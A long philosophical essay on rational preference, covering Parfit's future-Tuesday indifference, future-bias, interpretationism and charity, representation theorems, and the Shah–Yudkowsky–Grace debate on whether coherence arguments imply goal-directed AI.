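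Chappell defends neutrality in *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) by separating preferences from feelings. Parfit had pointed to the excitement we feel when the lights go down in a theatre, which seems perfectly reasonable even though it depends on how close the play is. Chappell agrees that it is reasonable and notes that we do not later regret it, whereas someone who chose a small pleasure soon over a greater one later would regret that choice. Regret works well as a test of irrationality for the patient who keeps changing her mind. But it cannot show that the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays all week is irrational, since he will never regret anything he does because of that indifference.

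### Caring less about the past

Most people also care less about pain once it is over. In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of very painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. While the nurse checks, he hopes that he has already had the ten hours. Philosophers call this attitude future-bias. If he gets his wish, his life will contain nine more hours of agony than otherwise, yet hardly anyone thinks he is irrational. Some think something would be wrong with a patient who didn't care whether the pain was past or future.

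This makes it awkward to condemn the bias towards the near. The usual complaint is that the mere timing of a pain cannot affect how much it matters, and if that is true, the patient should hope for the shorter operation. Phillips considers the reply that we can sensibly ignore the past because we can't change it. But if you knew you would be tortured this afternoon, you couldn't change that either, yet you would care about it far more than if it had happened yesterday.

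In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Tom Dougherty (2015) argues that future-bias is less harmless than it looks. He imagines Victoria, for whom five hours of past pleasure or pain count as much as one hour in the future. On Friday she has to choose between sunbathing and mowing the lawn on Saturday. She values a tidy lawn at 15, an hour's work at −10, and an hour in the sun at 10, so she prefers sunbathing by 10 to 5. Once the hour is over, she values the pleasure she had at only 2 and the work she avoided at only −2, while a tidy lawn is still worth 15. She now prefers mowing by 13 to 2 and regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new.

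The bias can also affect what she does. Victoria hates clearing rubbish from a riverbank, but she volunteers to do it and decides that five hours would be a fair sacrifice. After five hours, she finds that they count as only one, so it seems to her that she still has four to do. At this rate, she would have to work for 25 hours before she could go home with a clear conscience.

Victoria and the man who starts caring on Tuesday morning both get into trouble because their preferences shift over time. Someone could reply that Victoria should keep to her original exchange rate when she judges what she has already done, while still being glad that it is over. Dougherty's examples hardly count against the hospital patient's relief, since the patient isn't trading his pain for anything.

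Phillips argues instead that future-bias is neither rational nor irrational. In her view, we can assess the rationality of a preference between two experiences only if the person could, at least in principle, imagine both in a way that captures whatever makes her prefer one of them. When the experiences are pleasures or pains, the person must imagine them from the inside, as experiences she is having. Phillips concludes that no future-biased preference meets this condition. In the hospital case, the patient prefers the ten-hour operation because it is in the past, but if he imagines it from the inside, he imagines the pain as happening to him now.

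If Phillips is right, we can condemn the bias towards the near without having to explain why future-bias is any better. But agony doesn't feel any different on a Tuesday either, so the same reasoning might seem to put Parfit's man beyond criticism. Phillips allows that people also have preferences in a thinner sense, which consists in how they choose, and thinks we can understand the bias towards the near this way. The Tuesday man can also act on his preference, by booking an operation, while the hospital patient can't. Those who call the Tuesday man irrational could rely on this difference, but they would then have to explain why a preference that shows up only as relief should be exempt from criticism.

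### How much the intuition proves

Parfit's case against the Tuesday man ultimately rests on a judgment most people share, that the man's indifference is irrational. If that judgment is correct, he is a counterexample to the claim that every coherent preference is rational. He doesn't count against content neutrality, since the example works only because the axioms allow his indifference to future Tuesdays.

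The history of future-bias gives us reason not to trust judgments of this kind too quickly. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty says he shares the intuition that the hospital patient is rational, but has come to doubt that it is well founded. David Brink suggests that evolution may have given us the bias whether or not it is rational, and that we may favour past pain only because anticipating pain is unpleasant. A Humean could say something similar about Tuesdays. Creatures that ignored a seventh of their future would not have survived long, so we would find the man's attitude absurd even if there were no truths about what he should want. Parfit replies, in the 1995 interview, that anyone who gives up on reasons for caring must also give up on reasons for believing, and then has no grounds for believing the Humean. This reply is too quick, because a Humean might think, as Hume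 himself did, that beliefs answer to the facts in a way that desires don't.

We should also be careful about extending the judgment to other cases. Shemmer describes a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and truly does not care that he may end up disabled. Shemmer thinks we treat such people in many different ways, often without supposing they are irrational, and that the same goes for smokers and people who never buy health insurance. Agony is an extreme case, and people who agree about it may disagree about almost all milder cases.

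Part of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". A Humean can agree that the man will suffer horribly for nothing, and that his friends should stop him from booking the operation for Tuesday, while refusing to call him irrational. Parfit thinks it would hardly matter if Humeans avoided the word, so long as they agreed that some desires give us no good reason to act. But many Humeans don't agree. A subjectivist who counts only present desires has to say that the man has most reason to book the operation for Tuesday, and we can decide whether we believe that claim without mentioning rationality.

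Even someone who is sure that the man is irrational may not know why. In *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), Chappell says that the man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. Coherence in this sense requires more than satisfying the axioms. Chappell's explanation also assumes that pains on different days are alike in every way that matters, which the man denies. Another explanation is that agony is bad and everyone has a reason to avoid it, whatever day it comes.

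The two explanations differ over a man who doesn't care about his future pain on any day of the week. He draws no arbitrary line between days, but he ignores seven times as much agony as the man who ignores only Tuesdays. When it comes to other people, Parfit thinks that a man who cares only about victims within a mile of his home is irrational, while a man who cares about no one else at all is deplorable but perhaps not irrational. The Agony Argument commits Parfit to a harsher view of someone who neglects his own future pain, because it holds that we have reason to avoid agony whether or not we care about it. Our reaction to the man who ignores Tuesdays fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle whether he would become more or less rational if he stopped caring about Wednesdays too.

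## What fixes which preferences an agent has

Parfit asks us to suppose that a man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and nearly everyone who discusses the case grants this. But what would make it true? He might book every operation for a Tuesday, but so would a man who felt no pain on Tuesdays, or one who thought the only good anaesthetist worked on Tuesdays.

Interpretationists hold that a person's preferences, beliefs and desires are those included in the interpretation that makes the best sense of her as a whole. They also hold that no interpretation makes sense of her unless it shows her to be largely reasonable. This limits what people can want, but nobody can break these limits as one breaks a rule, because a person can't have a preference unless some good interpretation of her includes it.

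### Charity

Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker whose language we didn't know. Suppose a woman says the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. It probably means that it is raining, but it could mean that the sun is shining, if she is wrong about the weather every time. What she says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so we can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson proposed that we assume she is mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. He applied the principle to values too, saying that we should look for a theory on which the speaker is, by our own standards, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

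In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) poses a larger problem. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but not what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how we could discover them in practice, and he proposes six constraints that connect the physical facts to the mental ones. Four of them mostly concern Karl's language. For example, the rules we ascribe to it must be finite and should be reasonably simple, and Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The other two bear directly on preferences.

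The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory: whatever Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility, according to those beliefs and desires, of anything he could do then. The beliefs and desires must therefore be coherent enough to define expected utilities. Earlier we treated coherence as a demand that rationality makes of an agent, but here it is a condition that an interpretation must meet, at least roughly, to be correct. Lewis denies that this brings technical science into our ordinary idea of a person, because he thinks decision theory just sets out platitudes about belief, desire and choice in an orderly way.

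Lewis's Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's history over a crude one that would give him our own beliefs and desires. We should therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. There should also be some set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. If Karl refuses to drink from a clean well, we should first ask whether someone told him it was poisoned. Lewis stresses that the match is only approximate, because Karl's upbringing may have affected his basic values as well as his beliefs, including whether he learned to like raw eel.

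We have to apply these two principles to beliefs and desires together. Suppose Karl eats some bread. The Rationalization Principle permits us to say that he wants bread and believes that this is bread, but also that he wants to eat mud and believes that this is mud. Charity counts against the second account, since Karl has seen plenty of bread and mud, and nothing in his life would explain why he would mistake bread for mud or want to eat mud.

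### A saucer of mud

The example of wanting mud comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we would keep looking for a point, asking whether the mud symbolises something, whether he enjoys it, or whether he wants something to call his own. She thinks he would be talking nonsense if he answered that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that he therefore need not say what is desirable about mud.

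The point of wanting something need not be a good one. Anscombe finds a point even for Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good, because he at least keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. The man who wants a saucer of mud gives us no such point. We might call him irrational, but we would more likely doubt that he had told us what he wanted, since he may be joking or trying out a theory on us.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) uses the example to support his own view. He grants that there is no disputing about tastes, but thinks a basic craving for a saucer of mud would still be unintelligible. His claim covers only basic cravings, since a potter might want mud for a reason we easily understand. Lewis calls the limits on basic desires presumptive, which suggests that enough evidence could override them. He places similar limits on which hypotheses a person can find plausible before she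 has any evidence. Without these limits, we could defend any strange interpretation of Karl by crediting him with strange standards of evidence.

Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* (1989) connects the emptiness problem with interpretation, arguing that interpretation needs substantive limits on what people can care about. If an interpreter could split outcomes without limit, she could not use the demand for coherence to learn anything about what the agent wanted. Broome might call Herb irrational for hating to buy Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. An interpreter who follows Hurley would instead hesitate to say that Herb has this preference, and would look for another explanation of his choices, such as confusion about the prices.

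### Why the axioms are not enough

Savage's theorem might seem to make all this unnecessary for an agent with coherent preferences, by letting us read the agent's beliefs and desires off its choices.

To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, we would first have to know what it thought it was choosing between. The paperclip machine chooses the risky plan S over the cautious plan T. Suppose we swap "a million paperclips" and "no paperclips" in our description of both its preferences and its beliefs about what each plan will produce. The machine now wants as few paperclips as possible, and wrongly thinks that T offers only a 10 per cent chance of a million and a 20 per cent chance of none. The expected utilities stay the same, so it still chooses S. On this reading, the machine wants to avoid making paperclips but keeps making them by mistake. The axioms allow this, but we reject it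 because the machine can count the paperclips it makes and should have noticed its mistake, which is a judgment about what it is reasonable to believe.

Even once the options are settled, the same preferences can fit different accounts of an agent's beliefs. The theorem shows that only one probability function fits the preferences if the agent maximises expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) pointed out that without this assumption, the preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

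Suppose a woman has to choose between a picnic and a museum. The picnic has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the museum has a utility of 5 either way. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, the picnic has an expected utility of 3, so she chooses the museum. We can replace each of her probabilities p with 9p + 1, a version of Zynda's example that appears in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Her degree of belief is then 7.3 in rain and 3.7 in dry weather, and certainty is 10. These are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11 rather than 10. But her preferences stay the same if we also change the rule for choosing. For each possibility, we multiply the utility by the new degree of belief and subtract the utility once, then add up the results. This gives every option nine times its old value.

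| Account of her mind | Belief in rain | Belief in dry weather | Value of picnic | Value of museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| Zynda's alternative | 7.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 45 |
| Risk-weighted | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that Zynda's alternative describes the same state of mind in different units, like a temperature in Fahrenheit, but does not extend this view to every alternative. The last row of the table uses a risk-weighted rule like Buchak's. The woman in that row thinks rain only 60 per cent likely, but she gives a 60 per cent chance of doing better a weight of 0.7 and a 40 per cent chance a weight of 0.3. Whenever her options depend only on whether it rains, she makes the same choices as the woman in the first row, even though the woman in the first row is more confident of rain and she herself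 has an unusual attitude to risk. If the value of an outcome can also vary with the state of the world, her choices may not even show which of two events she thinks more likely.

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that we cannot base psychology on these theorems. They observe that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that this does not make it one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes has coherent preferences until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still prefers to do what will keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

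One could object that such a Holmes is impossible, because beliefs and desires cannot diverge from preferences in this way. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption to the theorem. If that assumption is a claim about real people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to buy groceries for $40 instead of $50, but not to buy a computer for $2,285 instead of $2,295. We could explain this by saying they especially like proportionally large discounts, but if we keep adjusting utility to fit every habit and impulse, it will become whatever part of their preferences their beliefs don't explain, rather than a measure of what they want.

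Alternatively, we could define beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem delivers. Most people, whose preferences break the axioms, would then have neither. Anyone who did have them would maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless. A constructivist such as Dreier can accept that utility only summarises an agent's preferences, but still needs to know what those preferences are and whether the agent's choices reveal them.

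### Goals and planning

People make mistakes, which gives an interpreter even more freedom. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity arises for every agent. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a choice for every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. An interpretation fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces the agent's actual policy.

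Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy. For example, several interpretations fit a chess beginner's play equally well.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | With a beginner's mistakes |
| To lose | With the same mistakes, but always aiming at the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
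| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | As badly as possible |

Watching more games won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every position. They show that choosing the simplest interpretation doesn't help either, whichever reasonable programming language we use. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The last three interpretations are about as short as any that fit her moves, because we can construct them from a list of those moves with a few extra instructions. The second is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the goal and reverses the planner to compensate.

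Sensible interpretations of people are likely to be longer, because they have to specify people's biases, which are complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible interpretations are longer, since nobody has formally defined a sensible interpretation. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which say what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. We usually agree about what other people are trying to do, so we must already share some of these assumptions.

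Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind, and the chess player shows why he needs both. The Rationalization Principle counts against reading her as always aiming at the opposite of what she wants, since her desires would then give her no good reason for her moves. It doesn't count against reading her as wanting to make exactly the moves she makes, because on that reading she gets what she wants every time. (Rohin Shah uses a similar trick to find a coherent goal behind any behaviour.) Charity about desires counts against this second reading. We can see why someone would want to win a game, but not why she would want, for its own sake, to move a bishop to one particular square on the twelfth move.

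In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams defends a theory developed from Lewis's and argues that structural rationality alone cannot pick out the right interpretation. We could describe a woman as having opinions and desires only about a small bubble of space around her body. Everything she sees reaches her inside the bubble, and everything she does begins there, so this description could make her beliefs and actions fit together. Williams excludes it by requiring the best interpretation to make her substantively rational, meaning that she responds well to her evidence and her reasons. If she has spent years writing to her sister abroad, she ought to believe that her sister exists, and it makes sense for her to care how her sister is.

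Looking inside the agent's head could give us more evidence of what she wants, but we would still need her behaviour to interpret it. Lewis allows such evidence, since he includes everything inside Karl among the physical facts. If we found that the chess player imagines her opponent's replies and rejects any move that she expects to lose, we would have good evidence that she wants to win. But first we would have to know that one pattern in her brain represents losing and that another amounts to rejecting a move, and we would learn this from how those patterns affect what she does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a similar doubt about trying to identify the beliefs and desires of language models, the programs behind chatbots, from their inner workings alone.

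### Choosing and preferring

Someone who takes preferences to be dispositions to choose may think none of this applies to her view. If preferring tea to coffee just means being disposed to choose tea over coffee, we only have to offer a person both to find out which they prefer.

However, a person's physical movements don't by themselves show what they chose. Lewis counts the movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths as raw behaviour, but not his signing a cheque, since that description already assumes something about his intentions. Likewise, we see Sen's polite guest reach for the small apple, but he could be choosing to take a small apple, to leave his host a big one, or to look polite. To apply a theory of preference as choice, we need to know which, because his choices form a cycle on one description and not on another. This theory therefore requires interpretation too, when we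 list the options.

The alternative is to treat preference as a state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg describe it as something like the state you are in when you truthfully agree that you would prefer going to a show to staying at home. Choices are then only evidence of preferences, and the two can diverge. For example, many people would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off their desk, though they know it is harmless. Meacham and Weisberg also imagine Jones, who in his own view has every reason to drink the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If all his choices are like this, they may be perfectly coherent, but a utility function based on them will represent him as a puritan, which doesn't match what he wants.

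Experiments on language models give a real example of the gap. When researchers offer a model pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, it reports preferring some to others, and some people have taken this as evidence that it has values like ours. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test of whether models will work harder to get what they say they prefer. The quality of the models' work changed when the researchers urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or set them a harmful task, but not when better work would bring about an outcome they had reported preferring.

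If preference is just choice, the models' answers may be all there is to their preferences. An interpretationist must also explain the models' effort, and the hypothesis that a model wants to save those lives explains only its answers. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and that sign was missing in these tests. The models may still have had some desires, since a desire to do what the user asks might explain why they responded to instructions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism lets even very simple creatures have beliefs and desires, as long as ascribing them explains their behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

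Lewis's later view also combines the two. He takes beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, and identifies each state by its typical causes and effects. This leaves room for a totally paralysed man with a rich mental life, and even for a madman whose states have very unusual effects. The state that typically makes people look for water could lead to something else in him and still be thirst. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that he had originally posed the problem too individualistically. He had asked only about the facts concerning Karl, which would have been the right question if Karl had been a unique being.

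### How much does charity exclude?

The paperclip machine may be such a unique being, with no normal members of its kind to compare it with. Charity seems to count against attributing its basic desire to it, because that desire is no more intelligible than the craving for mud, and no set of basic values would produce both its desires and ours.

But suppose we watch the machine for a year. It signs contracts for steel wire, moves its factory before a flood, hires an engineer to fix a jammed press, and borrows money when interest rates are low. The desire for paperclips explains all this if we also credit the machine with sensible beliefs about wire, floods, presses and interest. To give it a more familiar goal, such as feeding the hungry, we would have to say that it believes paperclips are food, and still believes this after a year of evidence to the contrary. Charity applies to the whole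 interpretation, so it favours attributing one strange desire over attributing hundreds of absurd beliefs.

Most of the machine's other desires are easy to understand. Like any manufacturer, it wants cheap materials and working equipment, and only its reason for wanting them is odd. Lewis's refined principle also allows for the effects of an agent's history. If engineers built and trained the machine to make paperclips, we can explain how it came to have this goal, as we can explain how someone came to like raw eel.

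We have much less evidence about the man with the saucer, because all we have is one remark. If he spent his savings on mud, carried it across a desert and wept when it dried out, we could hardly deny that he was trying to get it. Anscombe might reply that we still wouldn't understand what he saw in it, and that trying to get something is only part of wanting it. A strict interpretationist could say the same about the machine and refuse to call its goal a desire, but that wouldn't change what the machine does. Lewis, however, requires only that a system of beliefs and desires more or less conform to his principles, and he doesn't say exactly how far it can fall short.

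Charity gives us a stronger reason to reject an odd goal when that goal explains nothing that an ordinary one doesn't. We could say that the machine wants paperclips until the end of 2090 and staples afterwards. This fits everything it has done so far, but we have no reason to believe it. We would have a reason if the machine started buying staple presses in 2089.

At the extreme, suppose we rank every possible future history of the world at random. By the swapping argument, this ranking is as coherent as any other. An agent that pursued it competently might build half a bridge, learn Latin and bury a piano because these actions happened to lead to a history near the top of the list. We could explain its behaviour only by writing out the list, and we would learn no more from that than from a record of its movements. An interpretationist can reasonably deny that the agent has these preferences,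 or any. This is consistent with content neutrality, since a ranking can satisfy the axioms even if no agent could count as having it.

Philosophers disagree about whether charity leaves only one correct interpretation. Piers Rawling, discussing Davidson's view, thinks that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, can respect charity and fit the same behaviour. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two quite different accounts of a person's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that his constraints allowed this, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the constraints. He offers this as a creed rather than an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests how much the missing constraints might have to rule out.

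### Impossible or irrational?

If interpretation rules out indifference to future Tuesdays, nobody can have that preference, so nobody can be irrational for having it. Parfit's example is then not a case of a coherent person with an irrational preference.

Suppose we give the man a fuller history. He predicts accurately how much each operation will hurt, so we can't say he has a false belief about it. He screams as loudly on Tuesdays as he would on any other day, so he isn't detached from his pain, as Street's Indy is. On Mondays he will pay a lot to make Wednesday's operation less painful but nothing to make Tuesday's less painful. He has done this for thirty years, and when we ask him about it, he says that Tuesdays don't count. An interpreter should be slow to ascribe such a strange preference, but we would now have to explain away much of his behavior to interpret him any other way, and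 ascribing the preference makes sense of the rest of his life. He therefore has the preference, and we can ask whether it is irrational.

When we hear only that a man doesn't care about Tuesdays, we may find it hard to believe he really feels this way, and mistake that difficulty for a judgment that he is irrational. A Humean could explain part of Parfit's intuition this way. But the explanation gets weaker as we add detail. If someone has heard about thirty years of the man's Tuesdays and still finds him irrational, a failure to understand him doesn't fully explain their judgment.

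Charity also relies on a view about what people ought to want, and a Humean will ask where that view comes from. Lewis says we go by our own opinion, and asks whether it would be better to go by one we don't hold. A Humean can accept this if it means only that people tend to resemble each other, so we should start by expecting Karl to want what we want. On that reading, an odd desire is improbable but not mistaken. Williams's version is stronger, because it makes responding well to reasons part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. A Humean who thinks no desire is better supported by reasons than any other has to reject it.

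Even Williams's version doesn't settle whether an odd desire is irrational. An interpretation has to show that an agent is reasonable on the whole, but it can still ascribe some unreasonable attitudes to the agent. We understand the compulsive thief as a man with ordinary wants who also steals things he has no use for. The paperclip machine has sound beliefs about wire and floods, and its competence would be our evidence that it has its goal, but it could still have no reason to pursue that goal.

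## Is every behaviour coherent if preferences range over whole histories?

The agent that learned Latin and buried a piano started with a ranking of whole histories and acted on it. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can also start with anything an agent does and write down a utility function over histories that the agent maximises. He was answering the argument that a very intelligent machine will not waste what it values, so it will obey the axioms and maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue some goal relentlessly. But if every agent maximises some utility function, knowing that a machine does so gives us no evidence about whether it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

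### Shah's construction

A history is a complete record of what an agent has observed and done so far, and a policy gives its next action after every possible history. Shah's utility function is U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows its policy therefore gets the maximum utility at every step.

Suppose an agent has an apple and three pennies, and its policy is to accept every trade. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent ends up with an apple and no pennies. It seems to prefer cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, which would violate transitivity. On Shah's construction, however, it scores three out of three, because all it wants is to make exactly these trades in this order. Grace (2021),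 in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this with paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The traveller has spent money to end up where she started, but there is nothing wrong with that if she wanted a few days in Paris.

The construction needs a correction, suggested by a co-author of an earlier paper that had used the same idea. Suppose the trader makes an offer every minute and leaves when the agent runs out of money. If the agent could skip one offer to earn ten more pennies, it would score nothing for that minute but could then make thirteen trades instead of three. Breaking its policy once would earn it more points, so the policy would not maximise the function. To fix this, we make the agent forfeit all future points the first time it departs from the policy. Skipping the first offer then gives it a total of zero, while following the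 policy still gives it three. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that never stops, and he thinks either version works for such an agent.

Dreier had made much the same point in *Rational preference*. He argued that nobody's behaviour can reveal intransitive preferences, because no one faces exactly the same options twice. At the very least, time has passed. Maurice's defenders split "home" into two outcomes, while Shah's construction splits every outcome into one version for each way of reaching it.

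### One run, a whole policy, or every preference

"Any behaviour maximises expected utility" can mean three different things, depending on how much we know about the agent.

If we have watched an agent make only a single series of choices, some utility function always fits them, and we hardly need Shah's construction to find one. It can assign 1 to the history that happened and 0 to all the others. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that we could also suppose the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, since an indifferent agent may do anything. If we don't know what the agent believes, we can credit it with strange beliefs that made each choice look best. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, which we would normally call inconsistent. But accepting the second offer leads to having an ice cream and remembering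 having refused one, a slightly different outcome from accepting the first.

A whole policy contains much more information, because it includes what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. The corrected construction still provides a utility function for every policy, but only because histories record the agent's actions. Suppose instead that outcomes include only the fruit and the money the agent ends up with. The agent has one fruit and one penny, and the trader will make it a single offer. Whichever fruit it has, its policy is to spend the penny on the next fruit in the circle, and it knows exactly what it will get. If it maximises utility, then

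u(apple, 0) ≥ u(banana, 1), u(banana, 0) ≥ u(cherry, 1) and u(cherry, 0) ≥ u(apple, 1),

where the number is how many pennies it has left. If the agent would also rather have a penny than not, whatever its fruit, then

u(apple, 0) ≥ u(banana, 1) > u(banana, 0) ≥ u(cherry, 1) > u(cherry, 0) ≥ u(apple, 1) > u(apple, 0).

This makes u(apple, 0) greater than itself, so no utility function fits. The contradiction depends on how we defined an outcome and on our assumption that pennies are worth having. An agent that wanted to get rid of its pennies could follow the same policy coherently.

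Even when the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms rule out many sets of preferences over lotteries. An agent violates independence if, for example, it prefers history x to history y but prefers a coin toss between y and z to a coin toss between x and z. We could not explain the violation away by pointing to how the agent reached x, because x already includes that. So the strongest claim, that some utility function would fit whatever the agent preferred among all possible lotteries, is false.

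However, we can't observe such preferences directly. Nobody can offer an agent a lottery over complete histories, because the offer would have to be part of each history. As Shah points out, when we watch a policy in a predictable world, we only see one history chosen over others, never a choice between lotteries. To find out whether the agent violates independence, we would have to ask it about choices it could never face, as Dreier's test does, or find its preferences in some other way.

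Requiring preferences to concern states of the world at a single time might give the axioms more force, but it would exclude many ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. We might be unable to tell from the state of the world in any one year whether she had succeeded, since records get lost or falsified. Shah suggests a musician who wants to play a whole piece and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo adds that most people care to some extent about how they act as well as what results, so histories describe their preferences better than momentary states.

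Even with gambles, the axioms rule out much less if a theorist can redescribe the options freely. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, report a result that Grabiszewski proved in 2016 about Savage's theory. Suppose a problem has finitely many states and outcomes, and the agent's preferences over acts are complete, transitive and monotonic (roughly, an act that does at least as well in every state is at least as good). We can then always embed the problem in another Savage problem that preserves those preferences and in which the agent maximises expected utility. The Allais preferences meet these conditions, so they fit the theory once we choose suitable states. Cyclic preferences still don't fit, because they aren't transitive. Blume and colleagues conclude that the theory's empirical content comes from the meaning of the states and outcomes.

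Sometimes there are good reasons to change how we describe outcomes. Suppose a doctor thinks it worse for a patient to die after an operation if the patient would have survived without it. If we list only what actually happens to patients, her preferences between treatments may seem to violate the axioms. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that preferences of this kind satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when each outcome also includes what would have happened under the other treatments. The doctor's concern makes sense, so the longer description seems fair. A longer description can also make the preferences of the fruit trader's customer satisfy the axioms, although we have no idea why it would care about making those particular trades.

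### Yudkowsky: training selects for results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped popularise the argument from coherence, thinks that Shah's objection misses how the argument works. He imagines training an AI by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program so that it does more of whatever earns a reward. If the rewards depend on later results, the training will penalise any strategy that goes in circles. Evolution does the same to animals, which is why most of them behave as though they had ranked desires. Yudkowsky grants that an agent could have an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but he expects training to eliminate such preferences.

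One reader of Ngo's essay suggested a way to make this precise. We put two histories in the same outcome if no process that shapes agents in our world, such as training or natural selection, is likely to treat them differently. Suppose a robot twitches on the floor in some random pattern. The exact pattern makes no difference to any such process, so the outcome containing the robot's history also contains histories in which it twitches in other patterns. We can then no longer give maximal utility to its own pattern alone, as Shah's construction does.

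This makes the axioms informative again, and it is hard to fault as a prediction about the machines companies will build. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he observes that the argument now depends on facts about builders and training, and on the premise that the machine will care about results. That premise could fail in some cases. Someone else in the debate imagined a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market who don't care how much money they finish with and only want prices to display their favourite numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could easily take it from them. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that these players would soon go broke and that the remaining ones would trade coherently. That is true in a market where players need money to stay in the game, but what such a market rewards doesn't show what coherence requires.

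### Grace: a pressure towards coherence

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it might make some behaviours much more common. She also thinks Shah looks only at behaviour, whereas coherence depends on the agent's internal preferences. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

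Her main example is a program that manages someone's gym membership. It signs up for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to get morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for evenings only. If the program really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and merely weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though we could also say that it wanted exactly these deals. Grace thinks that agents who fix such conflicts will usually end up close to where they started. An agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about its own past sequence of purchases. It will also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively.

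The pressure to be consistent doesn't apply to every odd preference. Grace gives the example of an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Like Parfit's man, it has no conflict to resolve. Its makers might change it if they didn't share its view of Tuesdays, but they would be correcting its values, not an inconsistency.

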